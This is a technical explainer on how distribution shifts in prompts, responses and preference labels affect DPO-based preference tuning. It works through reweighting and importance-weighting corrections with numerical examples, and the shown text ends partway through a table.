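# Joint distribution shifts in language model alignment, and training methods that do not need to know the type of shift

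## Preference tuning and the three parts of its data

Preference tuning is a late stage in the training of a language model. A judge, either a person or another model, picks the answer it prefers from two answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model to produce answers like the preferred one more often. By this stage the model can continue text, because it has trained on a very large corpus, and can usually answer requests, because it has imitated written demonstrations. Preferences supply what demonstrations convey badly, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes as largely style and subtle tastes that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in capability.

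After tuning, the people who use the model may have different requests and tastes from those in the data. Statisticians call such a difference between training and use a distribution shift. Preference data have several parts, any of which can change, and the developer often cannot tell which has. Some training methods are meant to handle a shift without this information. Understanding them requires knowing what the data contain and what the training computes from them.

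Lambert gives the example of choosing between two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One tells the user to run through the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress first, then suggests a quick practice run and an early night. A judge can pick between them without anyone having to write the ideal reply. Training on the choice also moves the model away from the rejected reply, which imitating a demonstration does not do.

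A preference pair records one such choice. It consists of a prompt x, two responses y1 and y2, and a label b, which is +1 if the judge preferred y1 and −1 if the judge preferred y2.

### Where the pairs come from

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) describes an open collection of 233,319 comparisons. The researchers hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. Each annotator saw four responses to a prompt and chose one. The researchers supplied some of the opening prompts, and the annotators supplied the others and wrote every later turn of the conversation. The annotators went through a training phase and attention tests, and auditors checked their explanations for their choices. A researcher can convert each choice into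 pairs by matching the chosen response with each of the other three.

Other studies collect more than a binary choice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how assistants should use what they remember about a user, compared two responses using five options, from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. A label that can only be +1 or −1 cannot record the middle option or the strength of a preference.

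Companies can also collect choices from their own users, who see two responses in the product and click the better one. This costs less than hiring annotators, but *Users as Annotators* (2025) points to the lack of quality control. The company cannot decide what users ask or require them to judge the same pair twice, so it has trouble telling considered choices from careless clicks.

Many current preference pairs involve no human judgement. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for tuning directly on pairs now use a strong model to rate the outputs of other models. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture of over 100,000 pairs. For writing tasks, the developers used their own reward model to score sampled responses, while people built and annotated the pairs about following instructions. For safety, the developers used a system prompt to make the model write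 a refusal, which became the chosen response. *Olmo 3* (2025) pairs a response with a deliberately worse one. Lambert reports that the chosen responses came from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. The label in such a pair records which model wrote the text, so it can stand in for a human preference only to the extent that people would have made the same choice.

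Human labels for a pair are not fixed either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If each pair had one favoured response that raters picked with the same probability on both days, that probability would be about 80%. Ten people is a small sample, but the result fits the way researchers usually model preferences. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the common abstraction, in which each response has some fixed probability of beating the other for a given prompt, and disagreement is noise around that probability. On this view, b is a draw from a distribution, and preferences shift only when the probability itself changes, so one rater's change of mind does not count as a shift.

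### What DPO computes from a pair

The older way to use these data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a separate reward model to score responses, then uses reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring responses while staying close to its original behavior. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs neither the separate reward model nor the reinforcement learning. Developers still use DPO in 2026, and most of the robust training methods for preference data modify it.

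DPO works with two copies of a language model. The policy, π, is the copy that training changes. The reference policy, π_ref, stays frozen and serves as the point of comparison. The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which supposes that each response has a hidden reward r and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference:

p(y1 preferred | x, y1, y2) = σ( r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) )

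Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a function that turns any number into a probability. RLHF seeks the policy with the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty for distance from the reference policy, and a number β sets the size of the penalty. The solution to this problem has a known form. It takes the reference policy's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving that expression for the reward gives

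r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the rescaling constant. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is impractical. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the DPO margin:

m = β [ log( π(y1 | x) / π_ref(y1 | x) ) − log( π(y2 | x) / π_ref(y2 | x) ) ]

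The loss on one pair is then

loss = −log σ( b · m )

In the panicking presenter example, let y1 be the warm reply, which the judge chose, so b = +1. Suppose that partway through training the log-ratio is +2 for the warm reply and −3 for the blunt reply. The policy is then about 7.4 times as likely as the reference policy to give the warm reply, and about a twentieth as likely to give the blunt one. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. The implied probability that a judge prefers the warm reply is σ(0.5), about 0.62, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), about 0.474. Before training, when the policy and the reference policy are identical, the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If the judge had preferred the blunt reply, the same partly trained policy would have a loss of about 0.974 on this pair.

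The factor of 7.4 applies to the whole reply. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Spread evenly over 200 tokens, a log-ratio of +2 raises the probability of each by only about 1%. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) specifies this unnormalized sum, with β = 0.5, whereas the Index developers set β to 0.1. At 0.5, the example pair would have a margin of 2.5 and a loss of only 0.079, leaving little for training to reduce.

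Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, scaled by a factor that is larger the worse the policy currently ranks the pair. For the example pair the factor is σ(−0.5), about 0.38; for a pair with a margin of 0.5 in the wrong direction it is 0.62. Rafailov and colleagues call this factor an importance weight. In the literature on distribution shift, that term refers to how often such pairs will occur in use, but this factor reflects only the policy's current error on a pair.

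The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so values of −1 and −6 give the same margin of 0.5 as +2 and −3, even though both replies have become less likely in the first case. Lambert reports that DPO often lowers the probability of both replies in practice. The lost probability has to go to other responses, possibly ones that appear nowhere in the data. A growing margin therefore means that the policy separates the two recorded replies better, but it does not guarantee that the model will produce the chosen one.

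### The assumption inside the average

Training does not minimize the loss on one pair. It minimizes the average over all n pairs in the dataset:

average loss = (1/n) × [ loss on pair 1 + … + loss on pair n ]

Every pair counts equally, so a kind of pair that makes up 90% of the data gets 90% of the weight in the average. With enough data, this average comes close to the expected loss under the training distribution, which is the probability of each pair occurring in the training data. The developer cares about the expected loss under the deployment distribution, which is the probability of each pair occurring in the model's intended use. Jian and Yang (2026) state in *TPO* that standard DPO assumes the two distributions are the same. Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025) make the same point about RLHF in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models Under Deployment Distribution Shift*.

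In a hypothetical dataset, 90% of the training pairs concern homework and have an average loss of 0.3 after tuning, while the other 10% concern bereavement and have an average loss of 1.2. The overall average is 0.39, an apparent improvement on the untuned model's 0.693. If the developer then offers the model as a grief-support assistant and the proportions reverse, the average rises to 1.11, worse than the untuned model's, even though the policy has not changed.

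The original DPO paper addresses a mismatch of this general kind. In its basic recipe, the responses come from the reference policy, but developers would rather reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from a model they do not have. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference policy to imitate the preferred responses in the dataset, which narrows the gap between the model that generated the responses and the one DPO uses for comparison. This step helps fit the model to its training data but does not address later changes among users.

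### Three factors and seven shift types

To say what has changed between training and deployment, it helps to split the probability of a whole preference pair into factors. Lodkaew and colleagues write it this way on a poster about their method:

p(x, y1, y2, b) = p(x) p(y1, y2 | x) p(b | x, y1, y2)

The first factor is the probability that a prompt occurs. The second is the probability of the two responses given the prompt, and the third is the probability of the label given the prompt and both responses. The equation follows from the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution, so it requires no assumptions about users or models.

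A prompt shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, is a change in p(x). For example, a tutoring service tunes its assistant on questions from the school year, but in August its users ask about holidays. The training labels are still correct for their pairs, but the data contains too many pairs about schoolwork and too few about holidays.

A response shift is a change in p(y1, y2 | x). For example, users ask the same questions, but a new version of the assistant writes long answers instead of short ones, so a dataset of short answers no longer resembles the answers users choose between. Even a change of instruction can have a large effect. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed set of everyday prompts and looked for candidate answers that reflected traditional values, such as religious belief. On average, only 15% of sets of four independently written answers contained at least one. The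 figure rose to 60% when the researchers asked a model to write four answers together and make them represent diverse values.

A preference-label shift is a change in p(b | x, y1, y2). Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes about struggling with a loss. One group of users prefers a reply that affirms their faith, and another prefers a secular reply saying that healing takes time. The prompt and both replies are the same for both groups, but the likely label differs. If a model is trained on the first group's labels and then serves the second group, those labels are misleading, and collecting more of them would not help.

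Because the second and third factors are conditional, a change in the questions alone does not shift them. More questions about holidays bring more answers about holidays, but this is not a response shift if the assistant would answer any given question as before. Likewise, judges may reward accuracy in tax advice and warmth in condolences. Moving from one subject to the other changes which kinds of answers win overall, but the preference for any particular pair stays the same.

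A joint shift is any difference between the training and deployment distributions of whole pairs, including a difference in one factor alone. Each factor either changes or stays the same, which leaves seven shift types once the case of no change is set aside:

| Parts that change | An example |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Holiday questions replace homework questions |
| Responses | A new version of the assistant writes longer answers |
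| Preference labels | Users who like blunt advice replace users who like reassurance |
| Prompts and responses | The assistant takes on a new subject just as the new version arrives |
| Prompts and preference labels | The service opens in another country, where people ask other things and judge shared questions differently |
| Responses and preference labels | The new version arrives, and ordinary users replace hired annotators as judges |
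| Prompts, responses and preference labels | The service opens abroad with the new version |

"Label shift" has a different meaning in classification, where it refers to a change in how common each class is, as when flu becomes more frequent in winter while its symptoms stay the same. In preference data with the two responses in random order, +1 and −1 each occur half the time whatever people prefer, so these frequencies would stay the same even if every user reversed every preference. But many DPO datasets list the chosen response first. The label is then always +1, and a change in preferences appears as a change in the response factor.

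Two families of methods try to relax the assumption that training and deployment match. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each training pair by a number called its importance weight, so that pairs typical of deployment count for more. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) treats this as a basic statistical procedure. Worst-case training minimizes the loss under the least favourable distribution in a stated set, called the ambiguity set. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to DPO.

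## Why several shifts occur together and are hard to tell apart

A single event often changes two or all three of prompts, responses and preference labels, although the seven shift types are defined as if each could change alone. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts*, similarly observe that in machine learning generally, misleading cues and rare cases often cause trouble in the same task.

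### How one event changes several parts

ChatGPT's users and their requests have both changed since its release in November 2022. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among active users whose first names suggest a gender, about 80% had typically masculine names in the first few months, compared with 48% in June 2025. Use also grew faster in low- and middle-income countries. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of messages about paid work on consumer plans fell from 47% to 27%.

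Most of the fall came from changing use within groups of users who had joined at about the same time, not, as one might guess, from newcomers asking about recipes while early adopters went on drafting reports. The researchers found this by following each group over time, and could not have worked it out from the two totals alone.

Anthropic (2026) reports a similar change in its Claude chat service between November 2025 and February 2026. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. The company attributes this to winter breaks in some countries and an influx of more casual users. In a later edition of the same research, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rises from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A developer who collected prompts only on working days would therefore face a prompt shift at the weekend. Tax questions were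 eight times as common on the day before the US filing deadline as on an average day in May.

Usage trends at one service do not reliably predict those at another. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of long-run use, compared Microsoft's Bing Copilot with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. It reports that information gathering, a more complex task than looking up a fact, rose from 12.7% to 19.2% of tasks in Bing Copilot but fell from 22.7% to 11.3% in WildChat.

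These studies counted requests and did not ask users to choose between answers, so they are evidence of prompt shift only. Preferences do tend to differ between kinds of request. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) analysed choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models. On computer science and AI, visitors cared most about accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness, and hardly at all about humour. These priorities varied considerably across topics, but a change of topics alone is still only a prompt shift.

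A survey by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the preference labels could easily shift as well. They recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries. For each everyday prompt, participants chose among three responses that reflected different values. Their choices varied widely within every country. If a service began attracting a different part of the public, its users' preferences could therefore change even within one country, and those users would probably ask about different things too.

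The same users can also change over time. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) studied 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026 and found that participants raised increasingly diverse topics, and that most had revealed personal data by mid-2025. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that people's goals can change over months of use, as their age, personality or circumstances change, whereas current training methods assume fixed preferences. If a user starts with spreadsheet questions and later asks for advice about a divorce, the prompts have changed, and the user may also want a different style of reply.

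A new source of responses changes the pairs that raters choose between. When Zhang and colleagues sampled answers independently, only 30% of sets, on average, contained an answer reflecting survival values, such as physical and economic security. In the other sets, a rater who would have chosen such an answer had to pick something else. If a new model regularly writes these answers, raters can express a preference they already had. The old data contain few labels on pairs that include these answers, so the developer cannot easily check whether preferences have also changed.

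Tuning causes a response shift even if the users don't change. The pairs in a DPO dataset stay fixed while the policy changes, so the better the training works, the less the policy's answers resemble the ones people judged. The developer then releases the tuned model to users who may differ from the annotators.

### Three explanations for one number

An invented example shows why the resulting changes are hard to separate. Every prompt comes with one short answer and one long answer, and these pairs stay the same throughout. In training, 80% of prompts are type A, for which users prefer the short answer 90% of the time. The other 20% are type B, for which users prefer the short answer 30% of the time. Short answers therefore win 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of training comparisons.

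In deployment, short answers win only 42% of the time. At least three explanations fit this result. The mix of prompts may have changed, type A users may have changed their preference, or both may have changed by a smaller amount.

| | Mix changed | Preference changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A share of prompts | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Short answer preferred, type A | 90% | 45% | 60% |
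| Short answer preferred, type B | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Short answers win overall | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Weight on a type A pair, short preferred | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Weight on a type A pair, long preferred | 0.25 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Weight on any type B pair | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Best DPO margin for short over long, type A | 2.20 | −0.20 | 0.41 |

Each weight is an importance weight: the probability of such a pair in deployment divided by its probability in training. If only the mix changed, type A pairs fell from 80% to 20% of the total, so each should count a quarter as much, whatever its label. If only the preference changed, type A pairs in which users chose the long answer rose from 8% to 44% of all pairs, so their weight is 5.5.

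The last row shows the effect on the model. DPO's average loss on a pair is lowest when σ(m) equals the share of users who prefer the short answer, so the best margin m is the logarithm of the odds that a user prefers it. A negative margin means the policy should move towards the long answer. For type A, the best margin is negative only if preference alone changed.

Using the wrong correction reduces how often users get the answer they prefer. If the mix changed, a model that gives short answers to type A and long answers to type B gives users the answer they prefer 74% of the time. If preferences changed instead, the same model succeeds only 50% of the time, and long answers for everyone would do better, at 58%. But a developer who switches to long answers for everyone when only the mix has changed lowers the success rate from 74% to 58%.

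The table could have many more columns. Write q for the share of type A prompts, and a and b for the two preference rates. The overall figure fixes only that

q × a + (1 − q) × b = 0.42

which is one equation with three unknowns.

### What each kind of evidence settles

Prompts are easy to collect because users supply them without judging anything. If the developer samples 1,000 deployment prompts and finds that about 20% are type A, that finding rules out two of the three explanations in the table, but it does not prove that only the mix changed. With the same 20%, type A's preference for short answers could have fallen to 50% while type B's rose to 40%, and short answers would still win 42% of the time. Unlabelled prompts reveal only prompt shift, just as unlabelled response pairs reveal response shift. Neither provides information about the judgements unless the developer assumes that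 these stayed the same.

Labelled deployment pairs can separate the parts, since the developer can count the prompts of each type and then measure the preference within each. The sample has to be large enough. Suppose both parts changed, and the developer labels 100 pairs. About 40 will be type A, and an estimate of 60% from 40 pairs has a 95% margin of error of about 15 points either way. The developer would know that type A's preference had fallen from 90%, but could barely tell whether most type A users still preferred short answers. With 1,000 labelled pairs the margin shrinks to about 5 points. (IW-DPO, the method of Lodkaew and colleagues, uses a labelled deployment sample to reweight whole pairs, so it does not need to sort the change into types first.)

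The developer also has to know the relevant types, which is harder to check. Suppose that type A contains two kinds of prompt, unknown to the developer. In training, 90% of its prompts are quick look-ups, where 95% of users prefer the short answer, and 10% are requests for explanations, where 45% do. The average is 90%, as before. If the look-ups disappear in deployment, the measured preference for type A drops to 45%, as in the "preference changed" column, even though users' preferences have not changed.

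The same ambiguity affects changes in the user population, because the type of shift depends partly on what the developer recorded. If the prompt x contains only the user's question, the arrival of users with different tastes appears as a preference-label shift. If x also includes a profile of the user, the same event can be a prompt shift, because more prompts now contain profiles like theirs.

Several researchers have tried to measure how much each part of a shift contributes to a fall in performance. They study ordinary prediction, where X is the input and Y the outcome. For preference data, X would be the prompt with its two responses, and Y the label. The method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) first changes how Y depends on X while holding the distribution of X fixed, then changes the distribution of X while holding that dependence fixed. It makes the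 first comparison only on inputs common to training and deployment, because a prompt unlike anything in the training data has no earlier judgement to compare with the new one.

Even with perfect data, the size of each contribution can depend on the order of the calculation. In the "both changed" column, short answers fall from 78% to 42%, a drop of 36 points. Changing either the mix or the preference first brings the figure to 54%, so whichever is changed first accounts for 24 points and the other for 12. Averaging the two orders gives 18 points each, which is a reasonable convention but adds no information about the users.

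The number of changes that appear also depends on how the data is divided into factors. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) simulated a change in inputs together with a change in how outcomes depend on them, using 10,000 samples from each environment. Its estimates matched the known answers, apart from variance in the importance weights. The paper also tested the method with the wrong causal order, dividing the data into outcomes and then inputs given outcomes. In the invented example, when only type A's preference changes, the prompt mix stays constant, but type A's share of the comparisons that the short answer wins falls from 92% to 86%. Someone who starts from the outcome would therefore see two changes instead of one.

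*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) studies changes in how outcomes depend on inputs. It looks for a small set of features that can be used to update the old model and recover the lost performance. For an assistant, one such feature might be answer length. Using only a few features makes the diagnosis easier to understand, but it assumes that they can describe the change. The paper cites evidence that this kind of shift is the main cause of performance loss across a wide range of real examples. If the same is true of preferences, a developer who monitors only prompts is likely to miss the more damaging shift.

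### Why adaptation needs an assumption

These difficulties have a counterpart in the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how to learn from labelled data in one setting and perform well in another where labels are missing. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports impossibility theorems that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. They considered three assumptions that might make adaptation possible:

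- Covariate shift: the inputs may change in frequency, but the label for any given input stays the same.
- Small divergence: the rules available to the learner cannot easily tell the two sets of inputs apart.
- A good common rule: some single rule in that class predicts well in both settings.

Covariate shift combined with either of the other assumptions does not guarantee low error. According to the survey, even when covariate shift and small divergence both hold, a learner can still, with high probability, have an error above one half, which is worse than guessing between two options.

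Covariate shift assumes that an input occurring in both training and deployment has the same label in both. If no prompt occurs in both, the assumption is trivially true and does not constrain the labels of the new prompts. Small divergence means that the new prompts look similar to the old ones, but their labels could still all be reversed. Only the existence of a good common rule excludes this, and a learner without deployment labels cannot verify that such a rule exists. The survey adds that the covariate shift assumption is redundant when the other two hold.

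*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that it is often undesirable to deal with a shift by representing the prompts so that training and deployment look alike, because the procedure does not account for the information the representation loses. In the invented example, a representation that merged types A and B would make the two prompt mixes identical, but it would also erase the distinction that the right answer depends on.

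Impossibility theorems describe the worst case. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) raises this objection to a related hardness result from the same line of work, arguing that the result identifies a subclass of problems on which efficient adaptation fails. On this reading, the result does not apply to problems that were efficiently learnable before the shift. Real preference data may well be easier to learn from than a construction designed to defeat every learner, but we still need an assumption that explains why a given problem belongs to the easier class.

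### When the developer knows what changed

Developers sometimes have good reason to believe that only one part changed. For example, the data may include dates, or the developers may have caused the shift themselves. Correcting for that part alone can then be simpler than correcting for any joint shift. Methods that protect only the preference labels depend on a similar judgement about where the problem is.

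Dates are what Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, use. Their method, NS-DPO (non-stationary DPO), assumes that preferences change over time while the prompt distribution and the reference policy stay the same. Each pair has a time stamp t, and older pairs count for less:

loss on a pair = γ^(T − t − 1) × [ −log σ(b · m) ]

T is the present time step and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95 and T = 101, a pair from step 100 has weight 1, one from step 51 has weight 0.08, and one from step 1 has weight 0.006. The method does not require a model of how preferences change, but its theoretical guarantee requires a known limit on the total change and enough data at every step. For a simplified class of policies, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of pairs. Halving this bound takes about sixteen times as much data,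 compared with four times for standard methods that assume fixed preferences.

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on Llama 2 with simulated changes in preferences. In one test, they gradually shifted the preferences on survey questions about global issues from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO ranked the preferred response higher in more than 60% of test pairs, against around 55% for ordinary DPO. In another, they switched abruptly from one reward model's preferences to another's, and the gap reached 20 points when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels. When preferences did not change, NS-DPO matched DPO. In a third set of tests, however, they calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a developer would usually have to estimate. The weights would also favour recent prompts if the prompts had changed, but neither the theory nor the experiments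 cover that case.

The shift that tuning causes is easier to measure, since the developer has both models. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, address it in RLHF. The reward model learns from pairs written by the initial policy, π_1, and then has to score answers from a policy that reinforcement learning keeps changing. Its scores continue to rise while the quality of the answers stalls or falls, a problem known as over-optimization. The remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old pairs, weighted to resemble the current policy, π_i. The weight is a ratio of probabilities for whole pairs, and the three factors make it simple:

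weight = [ p(x) π_i(y1 | x) π_i(y2 | x) p(b | x, y1, y2) ] / [ p(x) π_1(y1 | x) π_1(y2 | x) p(b | x, y1, y2) ]

The prompt and label terms cancel because tuning the policy changes neither the prompts nor the judges. The developer can compute the remaining ratio from the two policies without new labels. In practice, the researchers retrain the reward model once or twice after long stretches of reinforcement learning, because retraining after every update would cost too much.

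On a summarization task with a model of one billion parameters, this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% for standard RLHF to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the weights, because the method also changes the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, measuring distance from the previous round's policy instead of the original. In a separate comparison with one random seed, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% with one retraining of the reward model and 71.7% with two. Most of the improvement therefore appeared without the retrained reward model, though that model may still be better. The researchers also flattened the weights heavily to reduce their variance, raising each ratio to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of one million into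 about 1.014.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, apply the same idea to DPO and its relatives, which they call direct alignment algorithms; their method is IS-DAAs. DPO can move probability to responses outside its data, and its loss restrains this properly only while the policy remains near the reference policy. IS-DAAs multiply the loss on each pair by

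weight = [ π(y1 | x) / π_ref(y1 | x) ] × [ π(y2 | x) / π_ref(y2 | x) ]

with a cap to stop a few pairs from dominating. For the presenter's two replies, log-ratios of +2 and −3 give a weight of e^(−1), or 0.37. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 leave the margin unchanged, but the weight is e^(−7), less than 0.001. So once both recorded replies have become unlikely, the pair almost ceases to affect training.

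Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a form of early stopping, which fits their results. In their summarization tests with weak regularization, several other methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined, while the weighted version of DPO kept improving or stayed level. On a dialogue dataset judged by GPT-4, weighted DPO had a win rate of 74.0%, against 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, it scored 6.33%, above DPO at 5.81% but below a rival method, χ-PO, at 6.85%.

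Both response corrections need the probability of each recorded answer under the model that wrote it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for data from other policies. IS-DAAs use the reference policy's probability as the denominator of the ratio, which is correct only if that policy produced the pairs. A public dataset with answers from several unknown models does not meet this condition, even when the developer is certain that only the responses have shifted.

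## Dynamic importance weighting: estimating the weights during training

Correcting for new responses is enough only if the prompts and preferences have stayed the same. Dynamic importance weighting uses a small labelled sample from deployment to estimate one weight for the whole example, so the developer does not have to say which part has changed. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) developed the method for image classifiers, and IW-DPO later applied it to preference pairs.

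### From a deployment average to a training average

Let s stand for a whole example, which in preference data means the prompt, both responses and the label. The developer wants the average loss in deployment but has mostly training examples. Multiplying and dividing each term by the training probability gives

Σ p_deploy(s) × loss(s) = Σ p_train(s) × w(s) × loss(s), where w(s) = p_deploy(s) / p_train(s)

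The right-hand side is the training average with each loss multiplied by its importance weight, w(s). The identity is exact if every example that can occur in deployment can also occur in training, because reweighting cannot account for examples that are missing from training.

This derivation makes no use of the separate parts of an example. They appear only if we expand the ratio with the chain rule:

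w = [ p_deploy(x) / p_train(x) ] × [ p_deploy(y1, y2 | x) / p_train(y1, y2 | x) ] × [ p_deploy(b | x, y1, y2) / p_train(b | x, y1, y2) ]

A part that has not changed contributes a factor of 1. The seven shift types differ in which factors equal 1, so a developer who can estimate the product does not need to know which type of shift occurred.

We can calculate everything in the example of short and long answers from the discussion of why shifts are hard to tell apart, because it has only four kinds of pair. When both the prompt mix and type A's preference change, the responses stay the same, so their factor is 1.

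| Pair | Training probability | Deployment probability | Prompt ratio | Label ratio | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, short preferred | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Type A, long preferred | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Type B, short preferred | 0.06 | 0.18 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Type B, long preferred | 0.14 | 0.42 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

A policy that fits the training preferences perfectly has an average DPO loss of 0.38 on the training distribution and 0.76 in deployment. The weighted training average is also 0.76. A developer who corrected only the prompt mix would use weights of 0.5, 0.5, 3 and 3 and estimate the loss at 0.50. Under those weights, type A pairs make up the correct 40% of the total, but users still prefer the short answer in 90% of them, instead of the 60% seen in deployment. Training would leave type A's margin at 2.20, although the best value for deployment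 is 0.41.

Assuming a shift type makes the ratio simpler. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), which credits importance weighting to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira, assumes covariate shift, so it needs only the ratio of input probabilities. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) assumes that the distribution of outcomes changes but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. The ratio then depends only on the outcome, and the method needs no labelled deployment data. Fang and colleagues make neither assumption in their general method, so they need a labelled deployment sample.

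### Why the weights and the model depend on each other

Counting works when there are only four kinds of pair, but not for photographs or conversations, where almost no example occurs twice. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. Fang and colleagues point out that estimating the ratio as a function of all those numbers and the label is not necessarily easier than classifying the image. The standard estimation methods were also a poor match for deep networks, because they solve a constrained optimization problem, while networks learn from small random batches.

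A trained classifier could help, because its inner layers turn an image into a much shorter list of features, from which the developer could estimate the weights. But a classifier trained on unweighted data learns features that suit the training distribution, and training a better one requires the weights. Fang and colleagues call this a circular dependency.

The static version trains a classifier on the unweighted data, uses it to calculate the weights once despite its biased features, and then trains a second classifier with those weights. The dynamic version trains a single network. For each batch, it estimates the weights with the current network, then updates the network using those weights. If the network improves, the next weights should improve too, though this is not guaranteed.

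### What to compare: features or losses

Fang and colleagues show in a theorem that compressing an example preserves its importance weight if the transformation is fixed, deterministic and invertible. For a finite set of examples, such a transformation gives each example its own output. That output has the same probability as the example in both training and deployment, so the ratio of the two probabilities, which is the weight, doesn't change. If two examples share an output, their probabilities add up and their separate ratios are lost.

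A network is not fixed while it is still learning, and it is not deterministic if it uses dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training. The developer can address both problems by freezing the network and turning dropout off while estimating the weights. Invertibility is harder to ensure because it requires the data to have a simple enough underlying structure and the network to be good enough to recover it, and in practice nobody can check either.

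The output of the network's last hidden layer is the obvious choice of transformation, but it fails this condition because it describes the input and not its label. In the four-cell example, the two type A pairs would look identical, as would the two type B pairs, so the best possible estimate would be 0.5, 0.5, 3 and 3, which are the weights for prompt shift alone. A developer who compares hidden features without labels has therefore assumed covariate shift, perhaps without noticing, even if every example in the deployment sample has a label.

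One way to restore the label is to split the data by label first. The weight is then the ratio of the label's frequency in deployment to its frequency in training, multiplied by the same ratio for the features within that label. Short answers win 78% of training comparisons and 42% of deployment comparisons, a ratio of 0.54. Among the comparisons they win, type A's share falls from 92% to 57%, a ratio of 0.62. The product is 0.33, the correct weight for type A pairs with the short answer preferred. However, this method requires splitting each batch by label, and with 100 classes Fang and colleagues had too few examples per class to do this.

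In *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) attach the label to the hidden features instead. Fang and colleagues had advised against this because label distances and feature distances are not comparable. Kumagai and colleagues estimate the weight with a small neural network, which does not have to measure such distances.

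Fang and colleagues prefer to describe each example by its current loss alone. The loss depends on both the input and the label, so this choice does not assume covariate shift. The mapping from examples to losses is not invertible, since very different examples can have the same loss. They argue that this is acceptable because the weights need only make the average training loss equal the average deployment loss for the current network. Many sets of weights do that, and the method estimates new ones after each update.

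The four cells show a gap in this argument. Suppose that partway through training, the policy favours short answers for type A and long answers for type B, each by a margin of 0.5. The loss is then 0.474 on pairs where users agree with the policy and 0.974 on pairs where they disagree.

| Pair | Loss | True weight | Weight from matching losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, short preferred | 0.474 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
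| Type B, long preferred | 0.474 | 3 | 0.77 |
| Type A, long preferred | 0.974 | 2 | 2.43 |
| Type B, short preferred | 0.974 | 3 | 2.43 |

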